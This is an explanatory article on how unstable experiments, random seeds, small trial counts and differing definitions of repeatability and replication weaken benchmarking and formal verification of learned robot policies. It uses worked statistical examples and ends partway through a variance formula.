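# Why unstable experiments weaken the benchmarking and formal verification of learned autonomous systems

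## What learned autonomous systems are and how they are tested and verified

An autonomous system makes decisions in response to its inputs without a person directing each one. Autonomous robots, which do this with a physical body, include driverless cars, pilotless aircraft and domestic assistants (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, 2019). Engineers used to write the control rules for such machines by hand from equations of motion. The most advanced methods now learn the rules from data. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes this shift for robot control in general.

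Learned rules are usually stored in a neural network, a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and nobody can tell what the robot will do by reading the weights. Engineers therefore run the system many times and count how often it succeeds, or they prove that a mathematical model of it cannot fail in a particular way.

### The loop from sensor to motor

A robot arm, for example, may have to put a cup on a shelf. Cameras capture images of the table, and encoders measure the angles of the arm's joints. Software turns these measurements into a command, such as a target angle for each joint. A controller converts the target into motor current, the arm moves, and the cup moves with it or slips. The cameras then record the changed scene and the cycle starts again. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) stress in *Physical AI* that this is a closed loop, because each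 action changes the environment and therefore the observations on which the next action depends.

The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that the system uses to turn what it senses into actions. In symbols it is π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o. The policies that Cowling (2026) ran on a small hobbyist arm in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* take in two camera images and six joint positions and return six target positions. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, describes a policy of this kind as a mapping from situations to actions, not a recording of one sequence of movements. If somebody nudges a cup, the next image changes, and the next command should change too. Many current policies return a batch of commands at once. One of Cowling's runs 100 commands before it uses a fresh image, so it cannot respond to anything that changes in the meantime.

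Designs vary in how much of the loop is learned. In one, a learned detector finds the cup in the image, and hand-written software plans the path and drives the motors. In another, a single network maps images directly to joint targets, and engineers hand-write only the motor control and the emergency stop. Training normally happens before the arm is used. During use, new observations change the arm's next action, but the network's weights can stay fixed.

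### Training, and what a seed changes

In reinforcement learning the policy improves through its own attempts. The designer supplies a reward, a number for each time step: say 1 when the cup stands on the shelf, with a small deduction for every knock against it. The learning algorithm then adjusts the weights, θ, to raise the expected total

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is an average over everything that chance can change in an attempt, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Early attempts are close to random flailing. Actions that tend to precede reward become more probable, and the flailing slowly turns into reaching and grasping. Physical attempts cost time and crockery, and somebody has to put the cup back after each one, so much of this training takes place in simulation.

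In imitation learning, a person who can already do the task steers the robot arm, often by moving a second "leader" arm that the robot copies, while software records the observation and the command at every instant. Cowling recorded 225 such demonstrations of one pick-and-place task, at about 17 seconds each. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, adjusts the policy's weights to make the recorded commands probable, by minimising the average of −log π(a | o) over the recorded pairs of observation o and command a. The software paper *LeRobot* (2026) points out that nobody has to design a reward and that the robot does less risky exploring. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reports that most policies that take a written instruction along with the images also learn from recorded examples, usually starting from a network already trained on web data. Cloning is weak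 where the demonstrations have no examples. A slightly crooked grasp produces an image unlike any in the recordings, the next command is a little worse, and the error can grow. As Gao and colleagues point out, a policy may therefore match the recorded commands closely and still fail at the task. Somebody has to run the policy to find out whether it works.

Both methods use random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting number called the seed. The same seed gives the same sequence. When Cowling trained policies on identical demonstrations with different seeds, the seed set the initial weights (for networks that started from scratch), the order of the examples, and the noise that training adds. In reinforcement learning, the seed can also affect the state in which each attempt begins and the actions the learner tries. A training run is one execution of a learning algorithm from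 one seed, and it produces one policy. Ten seeds produce ten policies from the same code and data, and these policies may handle the cup differently.

The question of whether a system works can therefore be about a policy or about a learning algorithm. Someone who buys the arm cares about the policy installed on it. A researcher who claims that a new algorithm beats an old one is comparing the policies that each algorithm tends to produce. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) measures variation across training runs separately from variation across repeated attempts by one fixed policy. Suppose a team trains the cup policy from five seeds and gives each resulting policy 20 attempts. The team then has 100 attempts, but only five samples of what the algorithm produces. If four of the policies succeed every time and the fifth never does, the overall success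 rate is 80%, even though no single policy has that rate.

### Trials, simulators and scores

A trial is one attempt by a finished policy at a task, in simulation or on hardware, and the success rate is the share of trials in which it completed the task. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, call the success rate the dominant measure in robot learning. The rate depends on how success is defined, and observers can disagree about what counts. Three of these researchers watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, put the cup down and tip it over. Two of them counted a failure and one a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend writing a detailed success criterion before the trials begin, and controlling the lighting and the positions of the objects at the start of each one. Cowling's rule shows the level of detail required.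 The ball must be in the basket within 30 seconds, and a ball still in the gripper at that point is a failure. A workable rule for the cup would require it to be upright on the shelf within 30 seconds, with the gripper open and clear of it.

Trials on hardware are slow. Most studies report only about 20 to 40 per policy, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Many more trials can be run in a simulator, a program that computes how the arm, the cup and the shelf would move and what the cameras would record. The policy can run there without alteration. Tani, Daniele and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated Benchmarking and Design for Reproducible and Accessible Evaluation of Robotic Agents*, define the robot as whatever takes in commands and returns observations, so a program can fill that role as well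 as a machine can. Simulated friction, contact and lighting differ from the real thing, and the resulting difference in the system's behaviour is called the sim-to-real gap.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, conditions and scoring rules for comparing systems. One for the cup arm might list ten starting positions for the cup, two shelf heights and three light levels, along with the 30-second rule. In Tani and colleagues' set-up, the benchmark supplies the environment configurations and computes the score from the robot's recorded states, while a simulator or a laboratory carries out the runs.

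Suppose the cup policy succeeds in 8 trials out of 10. Its success rate in those trials is 80%, but another ten trials might have given 7 or 9 successes. Ten trials only estimate the true rate, which is the policy's success rate over all the situations the benchmark stands for. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the trials by a statistical procedure that meets a set standard of reliability. If the team repeated the whole exercise many times with new trials, at least 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate. A range from 0 to 100% would always contain it but would give no information about it, so a useful interval must also be narrow.

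One common procedure is the Wilson interval. For k successes in n trials, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on automated robot training, lists the confidence interval for a policy's success rate for every possible outcome of ten trials. Eight successes give an interval of 49% to 94%. Ten successes give 72% to 100%, so a policy that fails a quarter of the time could still pass all ten trials. With 80 successes in 100 trials, the interval is narrower, from 71% to 87%.

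The Wilson formula gives only approximately 95% coverage. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated from the exact probability of each count, gives at least 95% for any number of trials but is wider, at 44% to 97% for the eight cups. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses this interval to bound failure rates and states that the trials must be independent and have the same chance of failure. A simulator can return to a fresh random state before each trial, but on a real bench the motors warm up, the light fades, and several failures in a row may share a cause.

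Such an interval also does not cover every source of variation. *HWAM* (2026), a paper on a humanoid robot, states that its intervals do not measure variation across training seeds. The 49% to 94% interval applies to one policy and does not show how a policy trained with the same algorithm from another seed would have performed.

### Proof, testing and validation

No matter how many trials the arm passes, some situations remain untested. Luckcuck and colleagues argue that testing and simulation alone are not enough to ensure that an autonomous robot is correct, or to certify it. They turn to formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for stating and checking what a system does.

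The starting point is a specification, a precise statement of the property the system must satisfy. Temporal logic is a common language for writing one. It adds to ordinary logic a few operators for time: G p means that p holds at every step, F p that p holds eventually, and p U q that q happens at some step and p holds at every step before it. "Get the cup to the shelf without spilling" becomes

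(not spilled) U (on shelf and not spilled).

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop on verification, distinguishes safety properties (something bad never happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens). The formula for the cup contains one of each. Specifications are also useful in testing. For example, Kress-Gazit and colleagues wrote one for a robot arm that pushes a bowl and used software to check recorded trials against it.

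Formal verification proves that a model of the system satisfies the specification. In model checking, software explores the states the model can reach. In theorem proving, the property is derived by logical steps from the model's definitions. A small case can be proved by hand. Suppose the specification is that the gripper never hits the panel at the back of the shelf. Assume that the distance sensor is never wrong by more than 1 cm, and that the arm moves only when the control rule lets it advance, by at most 2 cm between readings. The rule is to advance only when the reading exceeds 3 cm. The true distance is then more than 2 cm whenever the arm advances, so a step of at most 2 cm leaves a gap. When the arm does not advance, the gap stays the same. An arm that starts clear of the panel is therefore still clear after one step and, by the same reasoning, after any number of steps.

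No amount of testing can establish that last clause because, as Quartey notes, a run that has been safe so far cannot show that something never happens in an unbounded future. The proof covers every run, but only of the model, and it depends heavily on its assumptions. A learned policy makes the proof harder because the 3 cm rule is no longer a line that anyone can read. Whatever replaces it is somewhere in the network's weights, and the proof has to show that the network's output is acceptable for every input in a stated range.

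A proof also doesn't show that the specification was the right one. An arm that leaves the cup balanced on the edge of the shelf still satisfies the formula for the cup. In *Software Testing and Analysis*, Pezzè and Young (2008) distinguish verification, which checks that two descriptions agree, such as a design and its specification, from validation, which compares a description or the running system with what people actually need. In this sense, only someone who knows what the cup is for can validate the formula. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) use "safety validation" more broadly, for the whole process of ensuring that a system operates safely, including the search for violations of a specification in simulation.

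The success rate and the proof both rest on experiments. The proof assumes that the sensor errs by at most 1 cm, a figure that probably came from a few hours of measurements on one arm. Suppose a second laboratory builds the same arm, follows the same instructions, and gets 5 successes in 10 where the first got 8. Chance could account for that difference. Suppose it also finds that its sensor errs by up to 2 cm. A reading just above 3 cm may now mean a true distance just above 1 cm, and the next step can drive the gripper into the panel. The theorem is still correct about the model (an abstract guarantee), but it no longer supports the claim that this arm will not hit this panel (an operational guarantee). Researchers have competing definitions of when an experiment counts as replicated, but under any of them, it is unclear how much a score or a proof is still worth when the experiments behind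 it give different results the next time.

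## What it means for a robot experiment to be repeatable or replicable

The second laboratory in the cup example built the same arm and followed the same instructions. A roboticist might say that it tried to repeat, reproduce or replicate the experiment. These words refer to different checks, though many people use them interchangeably.

An experiment is repeatable if the same team gets the same result with the same setup. It is reproducible if a different team gets the same result using the original code, data or setup. It is replicable if a new experiment, with its own setup or data, supports the same conclusion. A laboratory that runs ten more trials on its own robot arm the next morning is checking repeatability. A second laboratory that builds the arm from the first one's instructions and runs the same policy is checking reproducibility. If the first laboratory concluded that a wrist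 camera makes the arm drop fewer cups, a third could test whether this is replicable by using another make of arm, other cups and a policy trained on its own demonstrations. The conclusion could hold even if the third laboratory's success rates were very different from the first's.

Deciding whether two experiments gave the same result requires a tolerance. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose main results other people have obtained again. Under ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), the results need only agree within a tolerance acceptable for that type of experiment, and the differences should not change the paper's main claims. For a pure computation the tolerance can be tight. According to the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), nearly bit-for-bit agreement can be expected in many such cases. With ten cups,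 8 successes followed by 7 is surely the same result. Whether 8 followed by 5 is also the same depends on a tolerance that the experimenters should have written down beforehand.

### The same words with other meanings

ACM took its first definitions from metrology, the science of measurement, where reproducibility means agreement between measurements made in different places, by different operators, with different measuring systems. ACM therefore originally said that a team had "reproduced" a result if it obtained the result with its own materials, and "replicated" it if it used the original team's materials. In *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), ACM swapped the two words to match other sciences. It did not alter the papers it had already badged, so "Results Replicated" on a paper from 2019 means roughly what "Results Reproduced" means on one from 2021.

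The National Academies define reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each collect their own data. These definitions suit computation well but are awkward for robots, because every physical trial produces new data. Neither definition specifies who does the work, so under a literal reading, a team that runs its own arm again on the same bench an hour later is replicating its study.

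Redfield's *Verification and the Scientific Method* distinguishes reproducibility, which means running the same experiment and getting the same results, from replicability, which means running a new experiment and drawing the same conclusions. It places reproducibility in robotics between the two, as running a similar experiment and getting the same outcome. It also defines generalizability as the ability to predict the outcome under new circumstances.

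Norton and Flynn (2024), in *Towards Using Multiple Iterated, Reproduced, and Replicated Experiments with Robots (MIRRER)*, use "replicated" in yet another sense. Their example is software that plans how a robot grasps objects. If a second laboratory tests the same planner on the same robot system with the same objects and lighting, it has reproduced the experiment. If it keeps the objects and lighting but tests a rival planner, it has replicated the experiment. A replication in this sense compares two products and need not check an earlier claim.

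Machine-learning researchers use these terms even more loosely. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers published since 2017 and presented as work on repeatability, reproducibility or replicability. Only about 46% were mainly about one of the three as defined at the start. The largest single group, at 20%, dealt with how to choose the better of two models. Others covered the incentives for careful work, or how to keep old code running.

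| | Same team, same setup | Different team, original materials | New setup or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM, until May 2020 | repeatability | replicability | reproducibility |
| ACM, since May 2020 | repeatability | reproducibility | replicability |
| National Academies | reproducibility, if the data are the same | reproducibility, if the data are the same | replicability |
| Redfield | reproducibility | reproducibility | replicability |
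| Norton and Flynn | repeated | reproduced | replicated, if only the robot system differs |

*Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues, 2023) surveys this literature and recommends definitions that agree with the three given at the start.

### One positioning test, two robots

In an older use from industrial robotics, "repeatability" is a property of a machine. ISO 9283, an international standard first issued in 1990, includes a test of how closely an arm returns to a commanded position. An arm that always stops 2 mm to the left of its target is inaccurate but highly repeatable. The standard expresses the scatter in the arm's stopping positions as a single number, typically related to the radius of a sphere that encloses 95% of the measured points.

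Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, adapted this test to the UR10e, an industrial arm, and the Unitree G1, a humanoid that has to balance on two legs while its arm moves. In the G1's test, the hand moves to a random place in a workspace at the robot's side, holds still for at least three seconds, returns to a reference point near the torso and holds still again. The test measures how far the hand ends up from where it should be.

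Weng and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times on each robot. The UR10e's average displacement was 0.017 mm every time, and the three averages agreed to the fifth decimal place. The G1's averages clearly differed between runs, as did the scatter within each run. By the standard's criterion, these differences were not due to too few samples. The standard recommends 20 to 50 samples per reference point, and the team took 250, although they used one reference point instead of the usual five.

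Weng and colleagues think the lack of repeatability may be partly due to the robot, but they also fault the test procedure. If the returns are independent and all have the same standard deviation σ, the average of n returns varies between executions of the test with standard deviation σ/√n. For a robot with σ = 1 mm, that is 0.22 mm after 20 returns, 0.06 mm after 250 and 0.04 mm after 700. An imprecise robot therefore makes a short test unrepeatable. A longer test can fix this because it gives a stable measure of the robot's imprecision, even though the robot itself is no more precise.

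More samples do not help if the averages keep differing by much more than σ/√n. In that case something has changed between executions, so strictly the test was never run twice with the same setup. A motor may have warmed up, or the calibration may have slipped. Weng and colleagues cite earlier criticism that real robots drift like this and that standard repeatability tests assume they do not.

Three executions are too few to tell these cases apart. Weng and colleagues then ran the procedure 200 times with 700 returns each, and the averages still varied. In another 200 executions of about 600 returns each, they rounded each average to the midpoint of a fixed interval, about 0.19 mm wide under their settings. All but four executions gave the same result as a reference run. The G1's average is thus repeatable to about a fifth of a millimetre, and the UR10e's to far better than a thousandth of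 a millimetre. However, a single return of the G1's hand can miss by more than its average varies. This matters for tasks that depend on one return, such as handling a cup on the edge of a shelf.

### Identical training runs

In simulation, researchers can remove variation altogether. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning in Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. Most links between a learning program and Gazebo pass messages through a separate layer of software. The messages arrive with varying delays, so an action may take effect several physics steps late. GzDRL runs the learner and the simulator in one process and advances the physics only once the action is in place. Over 100 trials from the same starting state, the simulated paths effectively coincided, whereas with the ordinary link they drifted apart.

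Haridevan and colleagues then trained policies to make a simulated drone hover. They ran the same learning algorithm five times with the same seed and five times with different seeds, and kept everything else fixed, including the hardware and the environment's own seed. They scored every policy on the same 20 simulated flights. The five same-seed runs produced policies with identical weights, and each scored 18.43. The different-seed runs averaged 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, which is a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 7%.

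The same-seed runs are perfectly repeatable, so a programmer can reproduce a fault while debugging it. But five identical runs provide no more evidence about the learning algorithm than one run does. A paper that reported only those five would show an average of 18.43 and a standard deviation of zero, and a reader could easily conclude that the algorithm is exceptionally stable.

It also does not establish reproducibility. Another laboratory would probably use a different processor, and Raff and colleagues point out that many mathematical operations may give different numbers on different hardware.

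Whether the result is replicable depends on the conclusion drawn from it. The claim that this algorithm can learn to hover in this simulator seems fairly likely to hold with different seeds, because the reported mean and spread imply that none of the five policies scored below about 15. The claim that it scores 18.43 does not hold when the seeds change. A claim that it beats a rival with a score of 17.5 might or might not hold, and how many seeds that comparison needs is a separate statistical question.

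The case also shows that the definition of repeatability doesn't specify whether the seed is part of "the same setup". A repeatability check tests the software if the seed is fixed, and the learning algorithm if the seed can vary. Both readings are reasonable, so anyone who calls a training result repeatable should state whether the seed was fixed.

### Papers that others can check

Roboticists have been trying to organise such checks for nearly two decades. In 2008 the European Robotics Network (EURON) started a special interest group on experimental method and benchmarking, coordinated by Fabio Bonsignorio and co-chaired by John Hallam and Angel del Pobil. The IEEE, the international engineering society, followed with a technical committee a year later. In Robohub's *Replicable and measureable robotics research* (2016), Bonsignorio complained that journal papers usually contain too little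 information to reproduce their results, and said it was time to give up "proof by video" and "it worked once in my lab".

By then there had been one special issue on the subject, in September 2015. In their editorial for IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2015), Bonsignorio and del Pobil called it the first publication to include a list of replicable research results. This was an achievement, but it also shows how little had come out of the first seven years.

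The same magazine then tried to make checking results part of publishing them. *The importance of research reproducibility in robotics* (Bonsignorio, 2017) announced that the magazine would accept "R-articles", whose experiments aim to be fully reproducible, and short articles by other people who had tried to replicate the results. The work would first go through ordinary peer review, and then other researchers would try to replicate it. IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine's *Reproducible Articles (R-Articles), Short Replication Articles (r-articles), Reply Articles* requires the data sets, the code, statistical measures of confidence, and a hardware description detailed enough to rebuild the robot or at least to identify it. The original team may publish a reply.

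Take-up was slow, and a year after the launch the editor was still appealing for submissions in IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2018). UC Merced's *R-Article Accepted* (2019) reports that the first R-article, on robot exploration, was accepted in May 2019, about 20 months after the call. The magazine's guidelines do not count the R-articles published since or the attempts to replicate them, so it is unclear whether the second stage has ever worked at any scale.

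The code needed to repeat an experiment is often missing. *Position* (2026), a study of code availability at computer-vision and machine-learning conferences, found that the share of accepted papers with training code available rose from 37% to 45% and then fell back to 39% over five editions of one conference series. Even published code is harder to reuse than it looks, as Cervera (2018) concluded in *Try to Start It! The Challenge of Reusing Code in Robotics Research* after examining code from papers at a leading robotics conference. Robot code is also often specific to one laboratory's hardware, according to *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (2023).

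Some highly cited papers on surgical robots do not describe their experiments in enough detail for others to reproduce them. *Reproducibility challenges in robotic surgery* (2023) checks the ten most cited experimental papers on these robots against eight questions from the EURON group, including whether the paper gives enough information to reproduce the work. The first five papers it discusses, starting with the most cited, all fail on that question. The most cited paper does not report the number of trials in its remote-control tests, the time taken, or who operated the robot. Even a full description would not make results comparable if laboratories measure different things. Norton and Flynn cite a survey and workshops that found no consensus in the field on metrics or protocols.

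### The case against exact repetition

Drummond (2009), in *Replicability is not Reproducibility*, disputed the assumption behind all this effort, arguing that running somebody's experiment again is mostly not worth the trouble. Drummond uses "replicability" to mean re-running an experiment exactly, with the original code, which is close to what is called reproducibility above. According to *Replicability or reproducibility?*, many authors in computational modelling switched the two words after Drummond's paper appeared. Drummond considers exact re-running the weakest possible check. It can catch fraud, but Drummond argues that fraud is too rare in machine learning to justify the work for authors and reviewers. In Drummond's view, the more a second experiment differs from the first, the stronger the evidence when their results agree.

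Drummond uses the speed of light as an example. In 1676 Rømer explained a shift in the timing of the eclipses of Jupiter's moon Io by supposing that light takes time to travel. Many astronomers preferred explanations based on Jupiter's orbit and its interaction with its moons. In 1729 Bradley found changes in the apparent positions of stars that a finite speed of light also explained, and this convinced the vast majority of astronomers. Timing Io again with the same telescope would not have ruled out the rival explanations.

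This argument works well when experiments agree, but varied experiments in robotics often disagree, and then somebody has to work out why. The National Academies note that a failure to replicate may reveal an unknown effect or may come from a simple mistake, and that finding out which takes time and resources. Researchers first need to know how much the result varies when they haven't deliberately changed anything. In the hovering experiment, the difference between two single training runs from different seeds has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.27, or about 1.8, which is 10% of the average score. If a laboratory moves the task to another simulator and gets a score 10% lower, it can't yet attribute the drop to the simulator, because a change of seed alone could produce it.

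Real flights have the same problem. Haridevan and colleagues flew one trained policy on a physical drone along nine different paths, with an average position error of 20 cm. Drummond favours this kind of varied test, and it gives better evidence that the policy works in general than nine flights along one path would. But because the team flew each path only once, nobody can tell whether a bad flight came from a difficult path or from a gust of air.

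Drummond's objection holds only for repetition that copies everything, including the seed. The five GzDRL runs were identical, so the last four added nothing. Repeating an experiment while letting random factors vary measures the spread of results, and without that spread researchers cannot interpret a disagreement between two experiments.

An experiment can have some of both. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) uses a shared seed to generate the same object arrangements in laboratories in two countries. One researcher rebuilt the scenes in both places, so a difference in scores cannot come from two teams reading the instructions differently. It could still come from the laboratory, the robot or the software, which all changed together.

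Norton and Flynn recommend a local baseline. They cite an experiment whose results differed by 20% between two laboratories under nominally the same conditions, which led its researchers to conclude that absolute scores on a benchmark task are "meaningless". A 20% difference between laboratories cannot account for the gap between a robot that nearly always succeeds and one that nearly always fails, so that conclusion is too strong, but the difference does rule out comparing a new planner's score with a slightly lower one published elsewhere. The laboratory should first run the old planner on its own robot, then the new one, and report which did better there. For software, this requires a second set of trials. If the component under test is a custom gripper, the laboratory also has to buy or build the old one.

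## When a difference between two learning systems is real

When a laboratory tests an old policy and a new one on the same robot, one of them will nearly always score higher. Two copies of the same policy would usually score differently too, so the laboratory needs to know whether chance could easily have produced the gap.

The sources of randomness that matter depend on the claim. To compare two finished policies, the laboratory needs enough trials of each. To compare two learning algorithms, it also needs several training runs of each, because the random seed affects the result. Extra trials cannot make up for missing training runs.

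### Twelve successes against sixteen

Suppose the old policy puts the cup on the shelf in 12 of 20 trials (60%) and the new one in 16 of 20 (80%). The 95% Wilson intervals are 39% to 78% for the old policy and 58% to 92% for the new one, so they overlap between 58% and 78%.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) points out that two intervals can overlap even when a direct test separates the policies. With 80 trials per policy and the same success rates of 60% and 80% (48 and 64 successes), the intervals are 49% to 70% and 70% to 87%. They overlap very slightly, yet a direct test gives strong evidence of a difference.

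Such a test assumes that both policies have the same true success rate and calculates the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. This probability is the p-value, and by convention researchers call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05. Fisher's exact test, a common choice for counts, takes the total of 28 successes as given and calculates how often chance would divide them at least this unevenly between two sets of 20 trials. For 12 successes against 16, p = 0.30, so equally good policies would produce a gap at least this large in about three comparisons out of ten. With the same success rates over 80 trials each, 48 against 64, p is about 0.01. If the old policy succeeded in 12 of 20 trials, the new one would need 19 successes in 20 for the difference to be significant.

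A p-value of 0.30 does not show that the policies are equally good. Kress-Gazit and colleagues prefer to estimate the probability that the policy with the lower observed success rate is actually better. They start by treating every success rate as equally likely and then update on the trials. Two of their pancake-flipping policies succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 trials, which gave a probability of 0.11 that the second was better. The same calculation for the cup policies gives about 0.09, so the new policy is probably better, but announcing that as an established result would be risky.

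Twenty trials each were never likely to settle the question. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of trials each policy needs is approximately

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Here 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5% and 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For true success rates of 60% and 80%, n is roughly 80 trials per policy (Fisher's test is stricter and needs about 90). With 20 trials per policy, the power is only about 28%, so most such experiments would miss a real gain of 20 percentage points. Those that detected it would overestimate it, because the gap must be at least five successes, or 25 points, to be significant under Fisher's test.

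Small gains take far more trials to detect, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Distinguishing a 60% success rate from 70% takes about 350 trials per policy, and distinguishing 60% from 65% takes nearly 1,500, both far more than the few dozen trials in a typical robot study.

### Blind trials in random order

These calculations assume that both policies faced the same conditions, which takes deliberate effort to arrange on a real robot. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested two shirt-folding policies from five starting arrangements of the shirt. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials. Both succeeded every time from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had by chance started from the easy arrangements more often, it could have looked far better than the other.

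Kress-Gazit and colleagues later reorganised their laboratory and tested the first policy again. From four of the arrangements, it had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials before the reorganisation, but it failed in all 8 trials afterwards. A drop that large would almost never happen by chance (p is about 0.002), so something in the surroundings had probably changed. If a team had tested its new policy before such a change and its old policy after it, the team would have found a large and highly statistically significant improvement that was spurious.

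The remedy is to alternate the policies within one session without telling the evaluator which one is running. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend dividing up the work. The person who designs the behaviour should write the success criterion, and somebody else should apply it. People who recorded the demonstrations should not run the trials, because they know how to arrange the scene so that the robot does well. Papers should report how many trials were run and when.

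The TRI LBM Team at the Toyota Research Institute applied these practices on an unusually large scale to test whether it helps to train a policy on many tasks first. The team trained "large behavior models" on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering hundreds of tasks, then fine-tuned them on one task at a time. For comparison, it trained single-task policies from scratch. The study includes 1,800 trials on real robots, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition.

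The team grouped the trials into bundles in which each policy ran once from the same starting arrangement. The order was random, and the evaluator did not know which policy was running. Any slow change in the light or the motors therefore affected all the policies about equally. To restore the arrangement between trials, the evaluator moved the objects until the live camera picture matched a stored image overlaid on it. Other people rechecked the scoring of roughly 27% of nearly 2,700 recorded trials and disagreed about success in 2.3% of them.

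Comparing several policies also raises the chance of a false positive. Five equally good policies can be paired in ten ways, and ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The team therefore used a Bonferroni correction, dividing the 5% among the pairwise comparisons on each task.

When the team pooled the tasks, the fine-tuned policies beat the single-task ones both in simulation and on real robots. The results for individual tasks were less clear. Under normal conditions, the fine-tuned policy had a significantly higher success rate on two of the three real tasks in its original training data, and on two of five harder tasks that were not in that data. Such mixed results are about what one would expect from 50 trials per policy, which by the formula above reliably detect a gap between 50% and 76% but would often miss a much smaller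 one. The tasks without a significant difference are therefore weak evidence that the extra training made no difference.

The Toyota team warn of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". The warning is justified at least for papers that claim gains of 10 or 20 points from a few dozen trials, because chance alone can produce differences that large in so few trials.

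The team also measured partial progress as the share of a task's steps that the robot completed. On this measure, the fine-tuned policy was significantly better on four of the five harder real tasks. A success rate does not capture partial progress. One of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' pancake policies succeeded in only 4 of 23 trials, but it flipped the pancake in all 23 and usually failed when it tried to pick the pancake up afterwards.

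### Stopping early without cheating

Evaluators who see results one at a time may be tempted to stop when the new policy is ahead, or to add trials when the result is not quite significant. Both practices make false positives more common. If two policies are equally good and a team runs an ordinary 5% significance test at five evenly spaced points during the trials, stopping at the first significant result, it will declare a winner about 14% of the time.

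A sequential test is designed to allow for repeated looks at the data. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) propose one such test, STEP, in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* The evaluator first sets the acceptable false-positive rate and the maximum number of trials. For every stage, STEP then specifies which combinations of successes justify declaring a winner and which mean that the trials should continue, so that the probability of a false declaration over the whole sequence stays below that rate. If the evidence is still weak after the last trial, STEP makes no decision. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

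Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to partial credit with a method called N-SCORE. It keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, in which the old policy scores r₀ and the new one r₁ on a scale from 0 to 1, the evaluator updates it:

X ← X × [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)].

The number ξ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each pair can change X, and the method may adjust it using only earlier pairs. The evaluator declares the new policy better when X reaches 20, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. With ξ fixed at 0.5, a success for the new policy paired with a failure for the old one multiplies X by 1.5, the reverse result halves X, and a tie leaves X unchanged. Eight wins without a loss would raise X to about 26.

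If the new policy is no better, the multiplier is on average at most 1, so X does not tend to grow. X then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 (a theorem called Ville's inequality). This limit covers the whole sequence, so the evaluator can check X after every pair.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues applied several sequential tests to the recorded trials of the Toyota study to see how many trials each test would have used. WSR, an older method, also accepts partial credit.

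| Test and measure | Real-robot trials used, of 500 | Simulated trials used, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| STEP, success or failure | 376 | 1,280 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 286 | 598 |
| WSR, partial credit | 260 | 604 |

The paper's headline saving of 70% comes from the simulated trials. On real robots, N-SCORE saved 43% and WSR did slightly better, so the saving there comes more from early stopping and partial credit than from the new method. All of the saving also comes from easy comparisons. When trials were scored only as success or failure, STEP reached a decision on two of the five real tasks, after 15 and 23 trials per policy. On the other three, it used all 50 without reaching a decision. Partial credit led to a decision on four of the five, but it measures something slightly different, since a policy can complete more steps on average without finishing the task more often.

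Sequential tests still need independent trials under unchanging conditions, and they do not correct for a rearranged laboratory. Researchers who can run only a few trials can also pool trials from several laboratories, as the RoboArena project does, or add simulated trials to real ones.

### How much the seed matters

All of these tests compare finished policies. The Toyota team are explicit that their intervals leave out the chance involved in training. They write the success rate of a training method as an average over the policies it could produce:

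P(success | data) = ∫ P(success | w) p(w | data) dw,

where w stands for a policy's weights and p(w | data) describes how likely training is to arrive at them. Fifty trials of one policy estimate P(success | w) for a single w. Repeating the training often enough to cover the other factor would have been very expensive. The pooled results give some protection, because each task had its own separately trained policies, but the fine-tuned ones appear to have started from the same pretrained network.

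A simple formula shows what is missing. Suppose a team trains m policies from different seeds and gives each one n trials. If μ is the average success rate of all the policies the algorithm could produce and τ² is the variance between them, the team's overall success rate has variance

τ²/m + [μ(1 − μ) − τ²]/(mn).

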